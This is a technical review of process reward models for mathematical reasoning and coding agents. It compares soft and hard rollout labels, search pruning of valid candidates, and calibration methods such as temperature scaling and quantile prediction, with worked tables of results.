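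*SCAN* uses this pattern to decide which solutions to label and which labels to soften. The policy first writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, and *SCAN* selects solutions from the problems that the policy usually solves. If a solution's final answer is correct, it labels every step 1 without running any rollouts. It runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers, and stops at the first step from which every rollout fails.

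The lenient hard rule applies to most steps, but the two steps before the apparent error get soft labels. The method divides each soft label by the policy's success rate on the whole problem to adjust for the policy's ability, and caps the result at 1. The table applies this to the four-step solution from the first section, assuming the policy solves the problem 80% of the time.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
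|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 8 rollouts | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Lenient hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *SCAN* label | 1 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0 |

If the real mistake is in step 3, the soft label avoids most of the hard label's error. If step 3 is valid, the soft label is much worse than the hard one. Late placement is the more common labelling error on these problems, so softening their labels is a reasonable bet.

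The researchers varied the number of softened steps. Softening two steps worked better than softening none, which makes every label hard, and better than softening the whole solution. This is the most direct test of softness among the methods in this section, though the results appear in a chart without exact figures. Dividing by the policy's success rate improved results further.

The *SCAN* reward model was trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. It had an F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 from human labels. Adding data from two other policies raised the score to 59.1. The paper's headline gain of 39.2 points is over the base model prompted to act as a judge, which scored 19.9, so it does not measure the effect of cleaning the labels. A fairer comparison is with the same base model trained on Wang and colleagues' rollout labels,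 which scored 28.9, although the training problems and policies also differed.

On the hard problems in OlympiadBench, the larger *SCAN* model still accepted only 47.8% of error-free solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. Softening cannot correct the label of a valid step if every rollout from it failed, because zero divided by the policy's success rate is still zero. The method also misses mistakes in solutions that happen to reach the right answer, since all their steps are labelled 1. In a check of 20 errors of each type, the reward model caught 15 calculation errors but only 10 conceptual and 9 logical ones.

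### Letting the reward model withhold judgement

Another approach keeps the labels hard but lets the reward model abstain. *FreePRM* labels every step of a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so when the answer is wrong, even the valid steps before the mistake get a 0. The reward model divides its probability among right (r), wrong (w) and a buffer (b) for doubtful steps. The loss is −log(r + b) for a label of 1 and −log(w + b) for a label of 0, so probability in the buffer counts as agreement with either label.

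Suppose 70% of a group of look-alike steps have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0. An ordinary two-class model would learn to score them 0.7. A model with a buffer can instead put most of its probability on the buffer and avoid nearly all the loss from both sets of labels. But it can do this for every step, even those with reliable labels. If b is always 1, the loss is zero and the scores are useless, a collapse the researchers observed.

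They prevented it by switching the buffer off at random. For each step, the buffer counts with probability b and is otherwise ignored. Suppose b is 0.98 and the other two classes have 0.01 each. The loss is tiny while the buffer is on, but about once in 50 times the buffer is off and the loss jumps to −log 0.01, or 4.6. The model can reduce that loss only by moving probability to the class that matches the label. These occasional large corrections pull it away from collapse. (The paper's formal proof of this does not work as written. It derives a negative gradient for b, which would make gradient descent increase b.)

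In an ablation on 20% of the data, switching raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 28.5 to 34.3. Tripling the weight of the last step, which has no buffer, raised it to 49.1. The last step's label is the most reliable because it is closest to the final answer, so the larger gain came from relying more on a good label. But the results were erratic. A weight of five instead of three gave only 35.9, and training on 40% of the data gave 41.7, worse than training on 20%. With that much variation, a gain of 5.8 points is weak evidence for switching.

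With all the data, *FreePRM* reached 53.0, compared with 28.9 for the same base model trained on the rollout labels in the same dataset. Part of the difference may come from the cut-off for calling a step wrong, since *FreePRM*'s F1 peaked when it treated every step with r below 0.9 as an error.

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same three classes without random switching. Its reward model has 0.6 billion parameters and takes the internal states of the eight-billion-parameter policy as input. Choosing among 32 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 137 of 260 competition problems, compared with 124 for majority voting. It also did better than a two-class version, according to a chart. So a buffer can be useful without switching, and collapse is not inevitable, though the paper does not explain why its model avoided it.

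### Labelling the change in success probability

A rollout label for a single step partly reflects how hard the problem is. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of difficulty by dividing the success rate after the step by the success rate before it. The step gets a hard label of 1 if the ratio is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Lu and colleagues apply a similar rule to the scores of a trained verifier.

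The ratio can correct both kinds of systematic error. If a mistake lowers the success probability only from 0.9 to 0.6 because the policy often repairs it, the ratio is 0.67 and the label is 0. The lenient rule would almost certainly give a 1. If a valid step on a hard problem leaves the success probability unchanged at 0.05, the ratio and the label are both 1, while an ordinary soft label would be about 0.05.

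Using a ratio adds random error, because both rates in it are estimates. Zhao and colleagues therefore use 32 rollouts per step on easy problems, 64 on most others and 128 on problems that the policy solves less than 10% of the time. If a step leaves the success probability unchanged at 0.5, the ratio from 64 rollouts still falls below 0.8 about 10% of the time, which gives a harmless step a hard label of 0. At a success probability of 0.05, this happens about a third of the time, even with 128 rollouts.

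A stricter threshold would make this worse. Zhao and colleagues report unsatisfactory results from requiring the success rate to rise with every step. That is unsurprising, since nearly half of all steps that leave the success probability unchanged would appear to lower it.

They also discard any solution where these labels disagree with those of a judging model, as in the Qwen study. This removes about 51% of the solutions and leaves 23,000 training examples. The reward model writes out its reasoning and runs code before it scores a step. It clearly outperformed a version trained on the same data to give a verdict directly, so the labels alone cannot explain its results.

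### Which errors softness reduces

If the reward model is meant to predict the policy's success, soft rollout labels have only random error, and rounding them adds systematic error.

If the reward model is meant to judge validity, the answer depends on whether the step is faulty or valid. The lenient hard label is never lower than the soft one, because any successful rollout raises it to 1. The table shows each label's average distance from the correct label with eight rollouts. The correct label is 0 for a faulty step and 1 for a valid one.

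| Success probability | Faulty step, soft | Faulty step, lenient hard | Valid step, soft | Valid step, lenient hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Soft labels reduce the error on faulty steps that the policy sometimes repairs, but increase it on valid steps from which the policy sometimes fails. They do not change the error on valid steps from which the policy never succeeds. When the success probability is 0.3, the strict rule usually gives a label of 0. This is closer to the correct label than the soft label is if the step is faulty, and further from it if the step is valid.

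The effect of softening therefore depends on the mix of steps in the data. *SCAN* softens labels just before an apparent error, where faulty steps are most likely, and keeps the rest hard. Softening does more harm in data like Zhang and colleagues' filtered set, where a judge has already confirmed the hard labels.

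## Do soft labels keep promising solutions from being dropped too early?

A low label on one step can also affect the steps after it. When preparing training data, researchers often remove every step after the first one labelled as wrong. During search, a system abandons partial solutions with low scores. Whether a soft label saves the rest of a solution depends on the rule for removing steps or abandoning solutions, although it seems safer in both cases because it gives a doubtful step some credit.

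### Removing steps from the training data

Zhang and colleagues removed the steps after an error because they considered their validity irrelevant and thought that keeping them might confuse the reward model. Duan and colleagues did the same with a judging model's labels, so each solution has either all 1s or some 1s followed by a single 0. This loses little if the 0 is correct. But if a valid step gets a 0 by chance, the reward model learns a wrong label and isn't trained on the valid steps that follow.

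Such bad luck is common on hard problems. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time from a valid step, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.8^8, or about 17%. A rule that accepts a step only if at least half of its rollouts succeed would reject this one about 94% of the time.

The risk grows with the number of steps. Suppose a solution has five valid steps in a row, each with a success probability of 0.2, and the rollouts from different steps are independent. The chance that at least one step has no successful rollout is 1 − 0.832^5, or about 60%. Doubling the rollouts to 16 per step lowers this chance to 13% but also doubles the compute needed for labelling. Without the extra rollouts, the training data keeps an average of 3.6 of the five steps under the lenient rule and 1.06 under the strict rule. Under the strict rule, usually only the first step is kept, and it is wrongly labelled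 0.

These figures assume the success probability stays the same at every step. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.9 as the solution progresses, the chance of a wrong cut under the lenient rule is only 22%, mostly from the first step. Wrong cuts are most likely when the difficult part of a problem comes late, because every step before it has a low success probability.

Soft rollout labels do not prevent these cuts, because they are 0 exactly when lenient hard labels are 0. Zhang and colleagues describe a single removal rule for both kinds of label, so their soft and hard versions apparently lost the same steps. Their comparison therefore does not test whether soft labels protect later steps. Luo and colleagues' binary search has a similar weakness. If eight rollouts from a valid step fail by chance, it searches the wrong half of the solution.

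Rollouts from later steps can show that an earlier step was labelled 0 only because its own rollouts happened to fail. Suppose step 2 is labelled 0, but a rollout from step 5 reaches the right answer. The right answer is then also reachable from step 2, because steps 3 to 5 are one possible continuation of it. A researcher could check for such successes before removing anything, but this check would also keep faulty steps that the policy later corrected.

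### Predictions with a cut-off

A trained model's prediction is rarely exactly 0, so a rule that cuts only at 0 would almost never remove anything, even after a real mistake. Researchers therefore set a cut-off above 0, and its value can matter more than whether the labels are soft or hard. The table shows how often a valid step triggers a cut. The last two columns assume a teacher that predicts the success probability perfectly.

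| Success probability | Hard label, any of 8 rollouts | Hard label, at least half of 8 | Prediction below 0.5 | Prediction below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | over 99.9% | always | always |
| 0.2 | 17% | 94% | always | never |
| 0.4 | 2% | 59% | always | never |
| 0.6 | under 0.1% | 17% | never | never |

When a step's success probability is 0.2, the lenient hard label keeps it 83% of the time, while a perfect soft prediction with a cut-off of 0.5 never keeps it. Extra removals may also partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' results worsened as they raised the cut-off for hard labels. A teacher that predicts whether a step is correct is less likely to drop steps because their success probability is low.

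In Duan and colleagues' system, a cut-off on soft predictions can exclude useful data. Their reward model has several output layers, called heads, that each score every step. The system sends a solution to the judging model if any step has an average score between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the heads disagree on it by more than a small amount. But it ignores all steps after the first one with an average score below 0.5.

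Suppose the average scores for three steps are 0.98, 0.03 and 0.60, and the heads agree closely on the first two. The system treats step 2 as the first error, ignores the uncertain score for step 3 and skips the solution. If step 2 is in fact valid, the judge cannot correct the mistake because it never sees the solution. Even so, the method matched training on the full set of labels with half the labelling budget.

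### Ranking and cut-offs in search

Now suppose a search has two partial solutions, A and B, from which the policy succeeds with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05. A reward model that has perfectly learned its training target would give them these scores:

| Training labels | Score for A | Score for B | Kept by a cut-off of 0.5 | Kept by a cut-off of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.30 | 0.05 | neither | A |
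| Hard, any of 8 rollouts | 0.94 | 0.34 | A | both |
| Hard, at least half of 8 | 0.19 | 0.0004 | neither | A |

Beam search that keeps only one solution chooses A in every case, because it uses only the order of the scores. A fixed cut-off uses their values, so its effect changes with the type of label. A cut-off of 0.5 drops the more promising solution with soft labels but keeps it with lenient hard labels. A cut-off chosen for one type of label should therefore not be reused for the other.

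*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a search will keep the k candidates with the highest success probabilities if its scores put every pair of candidates in the right order. The search would replace one of these candidates, i, with a worse one, j, only if it scored j above i, which the correct order rules out. If the order is right, the scores can therefore be badly calibrated, or all be too high on one problem and too low on another, without affecting which candidates are kept.

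Soft and hard labels can still lead to different choices in beam search because a reward model does not learn its target perfectly. It averages over steps that look alike, which can reverse a ranking, as shown earlier. Lenient hard labels also contain very little information about differences among good candidates, because a step is labelled 0 only if all eight rollouts fail. This happens about once in 256 times for a step with a success probability of 0.5, and once in 100 million times for a step with a success probability of 0.9. A thousand hard labels for each kind of step would include about four 0s for the first and almost certainly none for the second. The soft labels would average about 0.5 and 0.9.

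Rounding loses much less information among poor candidates. If each rollout has a 0.05 probability of success, two or more of the eight succeed only 6% of the time, so the count is nearly always 0 or 1 and the hard label loses almost no information. Soft labels should therefore help beam search most when it has several good candidates, and least on the hardest problems, where losing a rare promising solution does the most damage.

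### How often search drops every valid solution

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often search drops promising solutions too early. They ran beam search with two kinds of reward model, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as the policies. One kind estimated the chance of reaching the right answer and was trained on solutions labelled by their final answers. The other was trained on Wang and colleagues' published step labels.

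At each step, the search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it could keep. The researchers compared it with repeated sampling, which writes the same number of complete solutions independently and drops none. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct final solution. The table shows the difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. The difficulty levels come from the MATH benchmark, where 5 is the hardest.

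| Reward model and number of final solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Success probability, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Step labels, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Step labels, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search did better than repeated sampling when each method produced one solution but much worse when each produced 32, even though search generated about eight times as much text. However, coverage favors repeated sampling because it doesn't account for the difficulty of picking the correct solution out of 32, so search's losses in final accuracy could be smaller.

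To find the cause, the researchers examined failed searches that used scores from the model that estimates success probability to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each candidate 4 times on grade-school problems and 16 times on MATH problems, and called it valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the policy and problems, the search had generated valid candidates but kept none. In the rest, it had generated no valid candidates.

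This definition of "valid" is the lenient hard rule, and it probably inflates the figure. With 16 completions, a candidate with a 1% chance of success has about a 15% chance of counting as valid. Among 64 such candidates, at least one would almost certainly count. Some of the failures attributed to the reward model may therefore have come from steps where every candidate had almost no chance of success.

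Still, the reward model clearly made many bad choices. In a separate test on the first step, generating more candidates (up to 256) increased the share of problems with a valid candidate but barely increased the share for which the reward model kept one, and sometimes reduced it. A plausible reason is that more candidates bring more chances for a large scoring error. If a bad candidate outscores the only good one 1% of the time, at least one of seven does so 7% of the time, and at least one of 255 does so 92% of the time. Keeping several candidates makes such errors less harmful, but even when the search kept 16, it still dropped every valid candidate for some problems.

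These results suggest that soft labels alone would not prevent early dropping. Labels based on final answers average out to the success probability, as soft labels do, but a reward model trained on them still dropped valid solutions. It lost less coverage than the model trained on step labels, but the two models used different training data, and the researchers suspect that noisy and missing step labels explain the difference.

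*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found a similar trend with a reward model trained on rollout estimates of success. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets but often did worse with large ones. Some searches favoured solutions that repeated empty steps or stopped after one or two steps. Unlike in Yu, Li and Wang's study, beam search held up better on fairly hard problems than on easy ones. But Yu, Li and Wang measured coverage, whereas this study scored the final chosen answer and defined difficulty by how often the policy solved each problem.

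### Choosing candidates at random

Yu, Li and Wang also tried relying less on the ranking. They drew candidates at random with weights proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. At a low temperature, this method nearly always picks the highest-scoring candidates, while at a high temperature the choice is close to uniform. The size of the scores matters again, not just their order. The table shows the chance of picking A over B in the earlier example.

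| Training labels | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 92% | 56% | 51% |
| Hard, any of 8 rollouts | 99.8% | 65% | 52% |

At the lowest temperature, B has about an 8% chance of surviving with soft labels and about 0.2% with hard labels, so soft labels protect the weaker candidate in this example. When both candidates are good, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 for instance, hard labels protect the weaker one more, because the lenient hard-label scores are almost equal.

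All three temperatures made the search more likely to keep at least one valid candidate. At T = 10, the gain was 1.6 points on grade-school problems, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on level 5 problems when that level was left out of training. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the weights at T = 10 differ by at most 11%, so nearly random choice beat the reward model's ranking on the hardest problems. Part of the gain may come from variety, since the highest-scoring candidates may all share the same mistake. The researchers measured only single selection steps, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

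They also completed each candidate once and scored the finished solution with the same reward model. Using only that score raised the chance of keeping a valid candidate by 1.7 to 6.0 points. Averaging it equally with the original score helped less, and slightly hurt results on MATH.

### Predicting success before a coding agent finishes

Dropping attempts early saves the most computation when each attempt is long. A coding agent may read files, edit code and run commands for dozens of steps before anyone can test its work. Yao, Zeng and colleagues tried to predict the result from the unfinished attempt, using 500 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

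In their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), a language model uses lessons from earlier tasks with known results to write a list of weighted criteria for the issue, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug. The model then scores several attempts against the same list, and each attempt's score is the weighted average over the criteria. In a test on 100 issues, writing separate criteria for each attempt lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points, which fits the argument that ranking attempts well within the group matters more for search than calibrated scores.

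The search extends the best unfinished attempts by 20 agent steps at a time, with eight continuations per round. It also keeps some runners-up, so it can return to them if the leading attempts stall. The judging model scores each continuation against the attempt it started from, where 0.5 means no progress, and the search stops extending any continuation that scores below 0.5. If the model's scores are too low, the search could therefore drop a promising attempt even if the model ranked all the continuations correctly.

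The table shows the share of issues that the selected attempt resolved, with the tokens used per issue in brackets. The policies were Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Method | Nemotron | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% (3.2 million) | 64.5% (0.6 million) |
| Best baseline, scoring eight finished attempts | 63.4% (26.0 million) | 69.4% (5.4 million) |
| CER after 20 steps | 64.8% (4.0 million) | 68.6% (1.9 million) |
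| CER after 60 steps | 67.6% (9.1 million) | 71.4% (5.0 million) |
| Perfect choice among eight finished attempts | 76.2% (25.2 million) | 78.6% (5.1 million) |

For Nemotron, 20 steps were enough to match the best baseline at less than a sixth of the cost. The researchers observed that agents often fix small mistakes but rarely give up a wrong idea about the cause of a bug, so an attempt's early steps are a good indication of whether it will succeed. The later Qwen result is weaker evidence for early prediction because, by 60 steps, at least one attempt had finished on 483 of the 500 issues. On the 386 issues where no attempt had finished after 20 steps, CER resolved 63.7%, slightly less than the best baseline's 64.8%.

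The experiment does not show how many good attempts CER dropped. Completing an unfinished attempt once gives only a single success or failure, so measuring its chance of success would take many completions and a lot of compute. The closest figure comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers used CER scores to train a smaller policy. Among 21,938 pairs of attempts with different final results, the scores ranked the better attempt first 60.9% of the time.

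That is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, but even perfect probability estimates would fall short of 100%. If two attempts have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and only one succeeds, it is the more promising one 69% of the time. The trained policy still resolved 51.6% of test issues, compared with 49.7% for a policy trained on complete attempts and real test results. The researchers stopped every training attempt after 40 steps, whatever its score.

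Coarse scores can leave several attempts tied for first place. With one baseline, two or more attempts tied for the highest score on 57% of Nemotron's issues and 89% of Qwen's. A search needs another way to choose between tied attempts, and rounding scores to 0 or 1 would make ties more common. However, finer scores do not guarantee a better order. A trained reward model had ties on at most 3.2% of issues but chose worse attempts than another baseline, which had ties on 57% of Nemotron's issues and 31% of Qwen's.

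### Giving rare successes more weight

A label can also lie between the soft and hard versions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, start from a common objective in reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. From this, they derive the label for a partial solution:

r = (1/η) ln E[exp(η · outcome)]

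The outcome is 1 for a rollout that reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, E is the average over rollouts from the starting policy, and η is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. If a share s of the rollouts succeeds, the formula becomes

r = (1/η) ln(1 − s + s·e^η)

As η approaches 0, the label approaches s, the ordinary soft label. As η grows, it approaches the lenient hard label, which is 1 whenever at least one rollout succeeds. The table shows the formula's results for 16 rollouts, the number the researchers used.

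| Successes in 16 | Soft label | η = 2 | η = 10 | Lenient hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives rare successes more weight than a plain average does, because the logarithm rises more and more slowly. With η at 2, the first success adds 0.17 to the label and the sixteenth adds only 0.03, whereas each success adds 0.06 to an ordinary soft label. A rule that drops steps with labels below 0.1 would therefore keep a step with one success in 16 under this formula but drop it under ordinary soft labels.

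But the formula cannot help a step with no successes, because ln(1) is 0 and the label stays at 0. A rule that cuts at 0 therefore removes the same training steps for every value of η. The formula also preserves the order of any two steps that the reward model can tell apart, but it can change the order of averages. Suppose all the steps in one group have a success probability of 0.5, while half the steps in another group have 1 and half have 0.1. Soft labels average 0.50 and 0.55, so the mixed group ranks higher. With η at 2, the averages are about 0.72 and 0.62, so a search would choose the group with the lower chance of success.

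The experiments are a fifth comparison of soft and hard rollout labels. The researchers trained reward models with cross-entropy loss on about 1.5 million step labels from each of two policies. The table shows best-of-64 accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Policy and benchmark | Soft | Lenient hard | Entropy-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, grade-school problems | 88.9% | 89.1% | 89.5% |
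| Mistral, MATH500 | 39.7% | 40.1% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek, grade-school problems | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek, MATH500 | 50.9% | 53.1% | 53.5% |

Hard labels were clearly better than soft ones in only one of the four cases, DeepSeek on MATH500. The new labels did best in all four cases, but by small margins. The researchers also tuned η for each policy (2 for Mistral and 10 for DeepSeek), while the other labels had no such setting.

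They also varied η while keeping the rest of the method the same. On grade-school problems, best-of-64 accuracy rose from 86.1% at η = 0.1 to 88.8% at 15, then fell to 87.2% at 20. Accuracy on MATH500 followed no clear pattern. It was 41.0% at η = 1, 37.4% at 5 and 40.2% at 15, each with a standard error of about 2 points.

This comes close to isolating the effect of softness, but best-of-N scores only finished solutions and so drops nothing early. None of the experiments discussed here varies only the softness of the labels and counts how many promising solutions a search wrongly drops. An experiment could do this by training soft-label and hard-label reward models on the same rollouts, running the same beam search with each, and then completing the dropped candidates many times to estimate how likely each was to reach a correct answer. If the search keeps eight of 64 candidates at each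 step, completing each of the 56 dropped candidates 16 times would take 896 rollouts per step, or nearly 9,000 for a ten-step solution.

### The cost of keeping more candidates

Keeping more candidates protects promising solutions whether the labels are soft or hard, but it takes more compute. In Yu, Li and Wang's set-up, keeping eight partial solutions means generating and scoring 64 candidates per step, and keeping 16 means 128. Generating more candidates without keeping more of them did not improve coverage, and sometimes reduced it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* counts the compute for lookahead search as k + 1 times that of beam search when it looks k steps ahead, so looking three steps ahead takes four times as much. With equal compute, lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods.

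With eight rollouts per step, labelling every step of a ten-step training solution takes 80 rollouts, while stopping at a 0 on the third step takes 24. A precaution that takes fewer rollouts than labelling every step is to run eight more only when the first eight all fail. For a valid step with a success probability of 0.2, this lowers the chance of a wrong 0 from 17% to 3% and adds 1.3 rollouts on average.

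## How does the calibration of the labels affect the reward?

The searches described so far mostly compare candidates, which requires only that the scores be in the right order. Other decisions, such as how many solutions to sample for a problem, depend on the size of a score. For those, a score of 0.7 has to mean roughly a 70% chance of success.

### Measuring calibration

Two common measures of calibration are the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. To compute the ECE, we group predictions with similar scores into bins and find the gap between each bin's average score and its share of positive outcomes. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. The table shows both measures for 20 steps that a teacher has scored for correctness.

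| Score | Steps | Valid steps | Share valid | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The Brier score is 4.70/20, or 0.235. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.15.

If the teacher had scored the three groups at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the ECE would be 0 and the Brier score 0.205. The Brier score stays above 0 because valid and invalid steps within a group get the same score. Scoring every step at 0.5 would also give an ECE of 0, since half of the 20 steps are valid, but identical scores are useless for choosing between steps. The Brier score would then be 0.25, worse than the overconfident teacher's. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that measures based on bins can reward a model for making the same prediction every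 time.

When the target is success probability, researchers usually compare the scores with success rates from rollouts, not with single outcomes. The choice of target matters because the same scores can be well calibrated for step correctness but badly calibrated for success. This happens, for example, when 95% of the steps scored at 0.95 are valid but the policy solves the problem from only 10% of them.

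### From the teacher's labels to the student's scores

A reward model can be better or worse calibrated than the labels it is trained on. Suppose that each step is labelled using eight rollouts, and that the steps' true success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Steps where all eight rollouts succeed are labelled 1 but have an average success probability of 0.9, and steps where all eight fail are labelled 0 but have an average of 0.1. These extreme labels are overconfident because some of the steps were lucky or unlucky. A reward model that averages over similar steps corrects this, as it does other random errors, but one that memorises individual labels does not.

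Averaging cannot remove a teacher's systematic overconfidence. Suppose a teacher scores 1,000 similar steps at 0.95, and 810 of them are valid. The student's best prediction is the average label, 0.95, which is 0.14 higher than the true rate of 0.81. Rounding the labels turns each one into 1 and increases the gap to 0.19.

Calibration errors in opposite directions do less harm than errors in the same direction because they can cancel out. If the teacher scores half of the similar steps at 0.9 and the rest at 0.5, and 70% of each half are valid, the student learns the average, 0.7, and is better calibrated than its teacher. The same cancellation occurs in Xia and Wainwright's theorem.

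### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logit of every label by a constant T:

q′ = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = log(q/(1 − q))

A label of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 2 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81, the right label for the 1,000 steps above.

| Original label | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
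|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At temperature 2 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Unlike Bai and colleagues' clamping, temperature scaling keeps different labels distinct and in the same order. For preference labels, it also divides the target score gap by T, so with T = 2 the target gap for a label of 0.95 falls from 2.94 to 1.47. It does not change hard labels made with a cut-off of 0.5, because no label crosses that point.

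To choose T, the researcher tries several temperatures on a calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest Brier score or cross-entropy. The set contains steps that the teacher did not train on, each with an independent check. ECE alone can mislead, because a very high temperature pushes every label towards 0.5, which can look perfectly calibrated. The check has to measure what the label stands for. A human verdict could serve for step correctness, but the check for success probability should use rollouts from the policy that the reward model will score.

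Steps from the same problem should not be split between the training and calibration sets, since the teacher may be unusually confident on problems it was trained on. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) divided their data by question in *Distributional Process Reward Models* to avoid this leak.

A single temperature moves labels towards 0.5, so it raises the low ones. It can never move a label from above 0.5 to below it, but if a policy almost never solves the problems, a label of 0.95 may need to become 0.02.

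### Which uses need true probabilities?

A correction that preserves the order of the final scores doesn't change which solution best-of-N selects. But correcting the scores of individual steps can change how whole solutions rank. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.99 and 0.50, and another has 0.76 for both steps. The first averages 0.745 and the second 0.76, so the second ranks higher. At temperature 2, the first averages 0.70 and the second 0.64, so the first ranks higher.

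Fixed cut-offs depend directly on the values, as the earlier examples of dropped solutions showed. So do sampling budgets. If each solution is correct with probability p, the number of samples needed for a probability C of getting at least one correct solution is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

Suppose the reward model scores a problem at 0.5 but the policy's success probability is only 0.2. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the formula gives five samples. The actual chance with five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, and reaching 95% would take 14. An underestimate wastes computation. With a score of 0.05, the system would draw 59 samples when 14 would be enough.

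The formula is meant only to ensure that a correct solution is among the samples, and the reward model still has to pick it. The formula also assigns the most samples to the problems the model is least likely to solve. At a success probability of 0.001, it gives 2,995 samples, so any practical system needs a maximum. With a maximum of 64, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 6%. Park and colleagues' system uses the maximum on these problems, though they point out that it could instead answer "I don't know" or pass the problem to a stronger model.

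Scores that are calibrated on average can still miss the target success rate. Suppose the reward model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of problem, but the policy solves one kind 90% of the time and the other 10%. A score of 0.5 for every problem is perfectly calibrated, and with a 95% target it leads to five samples per problem. Five samples almost always succeed on the easy kind but only 41% of the time on the hard kind, so the average success rate is 70%.

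### Correcting the scores with quantiles

Park and colleagues therefore replaced the single score with a cautious estimate. They sampled 500 questions from the MATH training set, had each policy write solutions, and ran rollouts from every partial solution to measure its success rate. They then gave the reward model a new output layer that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of that rate.

The training loss makes the three outputs differ. For the 10% output, it penalizes overestimating the success rate nine times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount, so the best prediction is a value that the true rate falls below only about 10% of the time. In the example with two kinds of problem, the 10% quantile is 0.1 and the budget rises from five samples to 29.

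The main tests used the seven-billion-parameter reward model that Zhang and colleagues released, with six policies of one to eight billion parameters. The AIME problems come from two years of an American mathematics competition and are much harder than those in MATH500. The table gives the ECE for three of the policies, using the median as the corrected score.

| Policy | MATH500, original | MATH500, corrected | AIME, original | AIME, corrected |
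|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the original errors were overestimates. These overestimates are not entirely a fault in the reward model, because its training labels measured whether steps were valid, not whether the policy would succeed. The reward model also receives no information about which policy will continue the solution, so it cannot lower its score for a weak policy.

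The most striking figure, 0.004, is the least informative, because Llama-3.2-1B solves AIME problems in about 0.4% of its attempts, so predicting 0 every time would do about as well. On MATH500, the correction helped less with the stronger policies. For two of the six, a variant of ECE that weights every bin equally got slightly worse.

Park and colleagues also tried three standard corrections that map each raw score to a new one: temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits the best non-decreasing curve) and histogram binning (which replaces each score with the average success rate in its bin). These corrections reduced the error for weak policies that the reward model overestimated nearly everywhere, but typically failed to calibrate well on AIME. They always give two problems with the same raw score the same corrected score, whereas the quantile layer can give them different scores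 because it also uses the reward model's internal state.

The next table shows how the correction affected adaptive sampling, with a target of 99%, the 10% quantile and at most 64 samples. The original reward model chose among the samples in every case.

| Policy and problems | One solution | Best of 64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, corrected scores | Share of the 64 samples used after correction |
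|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
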